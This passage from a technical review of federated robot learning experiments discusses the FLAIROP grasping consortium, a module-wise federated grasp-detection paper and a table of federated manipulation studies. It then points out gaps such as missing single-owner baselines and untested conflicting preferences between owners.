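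Opening and closing the same drawer are directly opposed goals, and both succeeded here in the same federation. But the owners shared only the encoder, and each kept their own policy. The experiment supports keeping the policy local and doesn't test whether opposed goals can survive in a single shared policy.

### Robots at separate organizations

FLAIROP, the German-Canadian grasping project with five picking stations, came closest to a federation of real industrial owners. According to KIT's *FLAIROP* page, one aim was to find out how data from several plants or companies could improve on training with a single robot, a comparison an owner needs before joining.

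Festo's *New AI methods improve picking by robots* reports that data from picking cells in different organizations improved the detection of grasp points. Neither this release nor KIT's gives a success rate, so it is unclear how large the improvement was or how it was divided between the stations. The team also built a large simulated dataset to train robots on items they hadn't seen before, which makes it harder to tell how much the exchange between real stations contributed.

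The owners were partners in a consortium, not competitors. Festo led it and built the stations, while KIT developed the grasping algorithm and the federated learning framework. The University of Waterloo worked on object recognition, and the company Darwin AI worked on optimizing the networks. Festo and KIT describe joint training by different companies as a future step.

*Communication-Efficient Module-Wise Federated Learning for Grasp Pose Detection in Cluttered Environments* (2025) tested federated grasping models on a physical robot, a UR5e arm that had to clear piles of six to eight household and workshop objects. The baseline model succeeded in 62% of 56 attempts, and a model trained with the paper's module-wise method did better. The test shows that federated training can produce a usable grasping model. Both models ran on the same arm, so the test doesn't show how well such a model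 would serve several owners with different equipment.

### What the experiments didn't measure

Most of these studies vary the tasks, scenes or hardware and report an average.

| Experiment | What differed between clients | What the score covers | Compared with training alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECENT-VLA, simulated | Tasks | All 40 tasks | No |
| DECENT-VLA, physical | Tasks, scenes, calibration, operators | All six tasks, at every site | No |
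| ForgeVLA | Tasks | One suite at a time | No |
| FLAME | Appearance and object size | Ten new environments | No |
| FEDORA | Quality of recordings | The shared policy's return | Yes, in simulation |
| F-DRL | Tasks and their rewards | Each client's own task | Yes |
| FLAIROP | Sites | No published figures | No published figures |

None of these experiments gave owners opposed rewards and then averaged their complete policies. FedGuide varied how much clients valued speed, energy and stability, but each client kept its own policy and the results were reported as averages. None of the experiments involved companies that were actually competing and had reasons to hold back data or leave.

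Only tests in simulation have compared the shared policy with policies each owner trained alone. F-DRL and FEDORA made this comparison, as did FedDIA for each type of arena, FedDRMan for each suite, and FLEET-MERGE against 50 single-task policies. FedVLA's tests on a physical arm had no such baseline, and neither did the tests at two and three sites.

Duan and colleagues could have added the missing baseline with only 60 more trials, by training one local policy at each of the three sites and trying it ten times on each of that site's two tasks. A local policy might well have beaten the federated policy's 43.3%, because it would never have seen another arm's calibration. For any one owner, four of the six tasks in that score also came from other sites, and the owner may not care about those.

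The same arms could test a difference in preferences. Suppose operators at one site always lift the cube 20 centimeters before moving it, to clear fragile equipment, while operators at another lift it 5 centimeters to save time. Both sites use the same written instruction. If the averaged policy lifted the cube about 12 centimeters at both sites, it would follow neither owner's wishes, but it could still score 100% by completing every stack.
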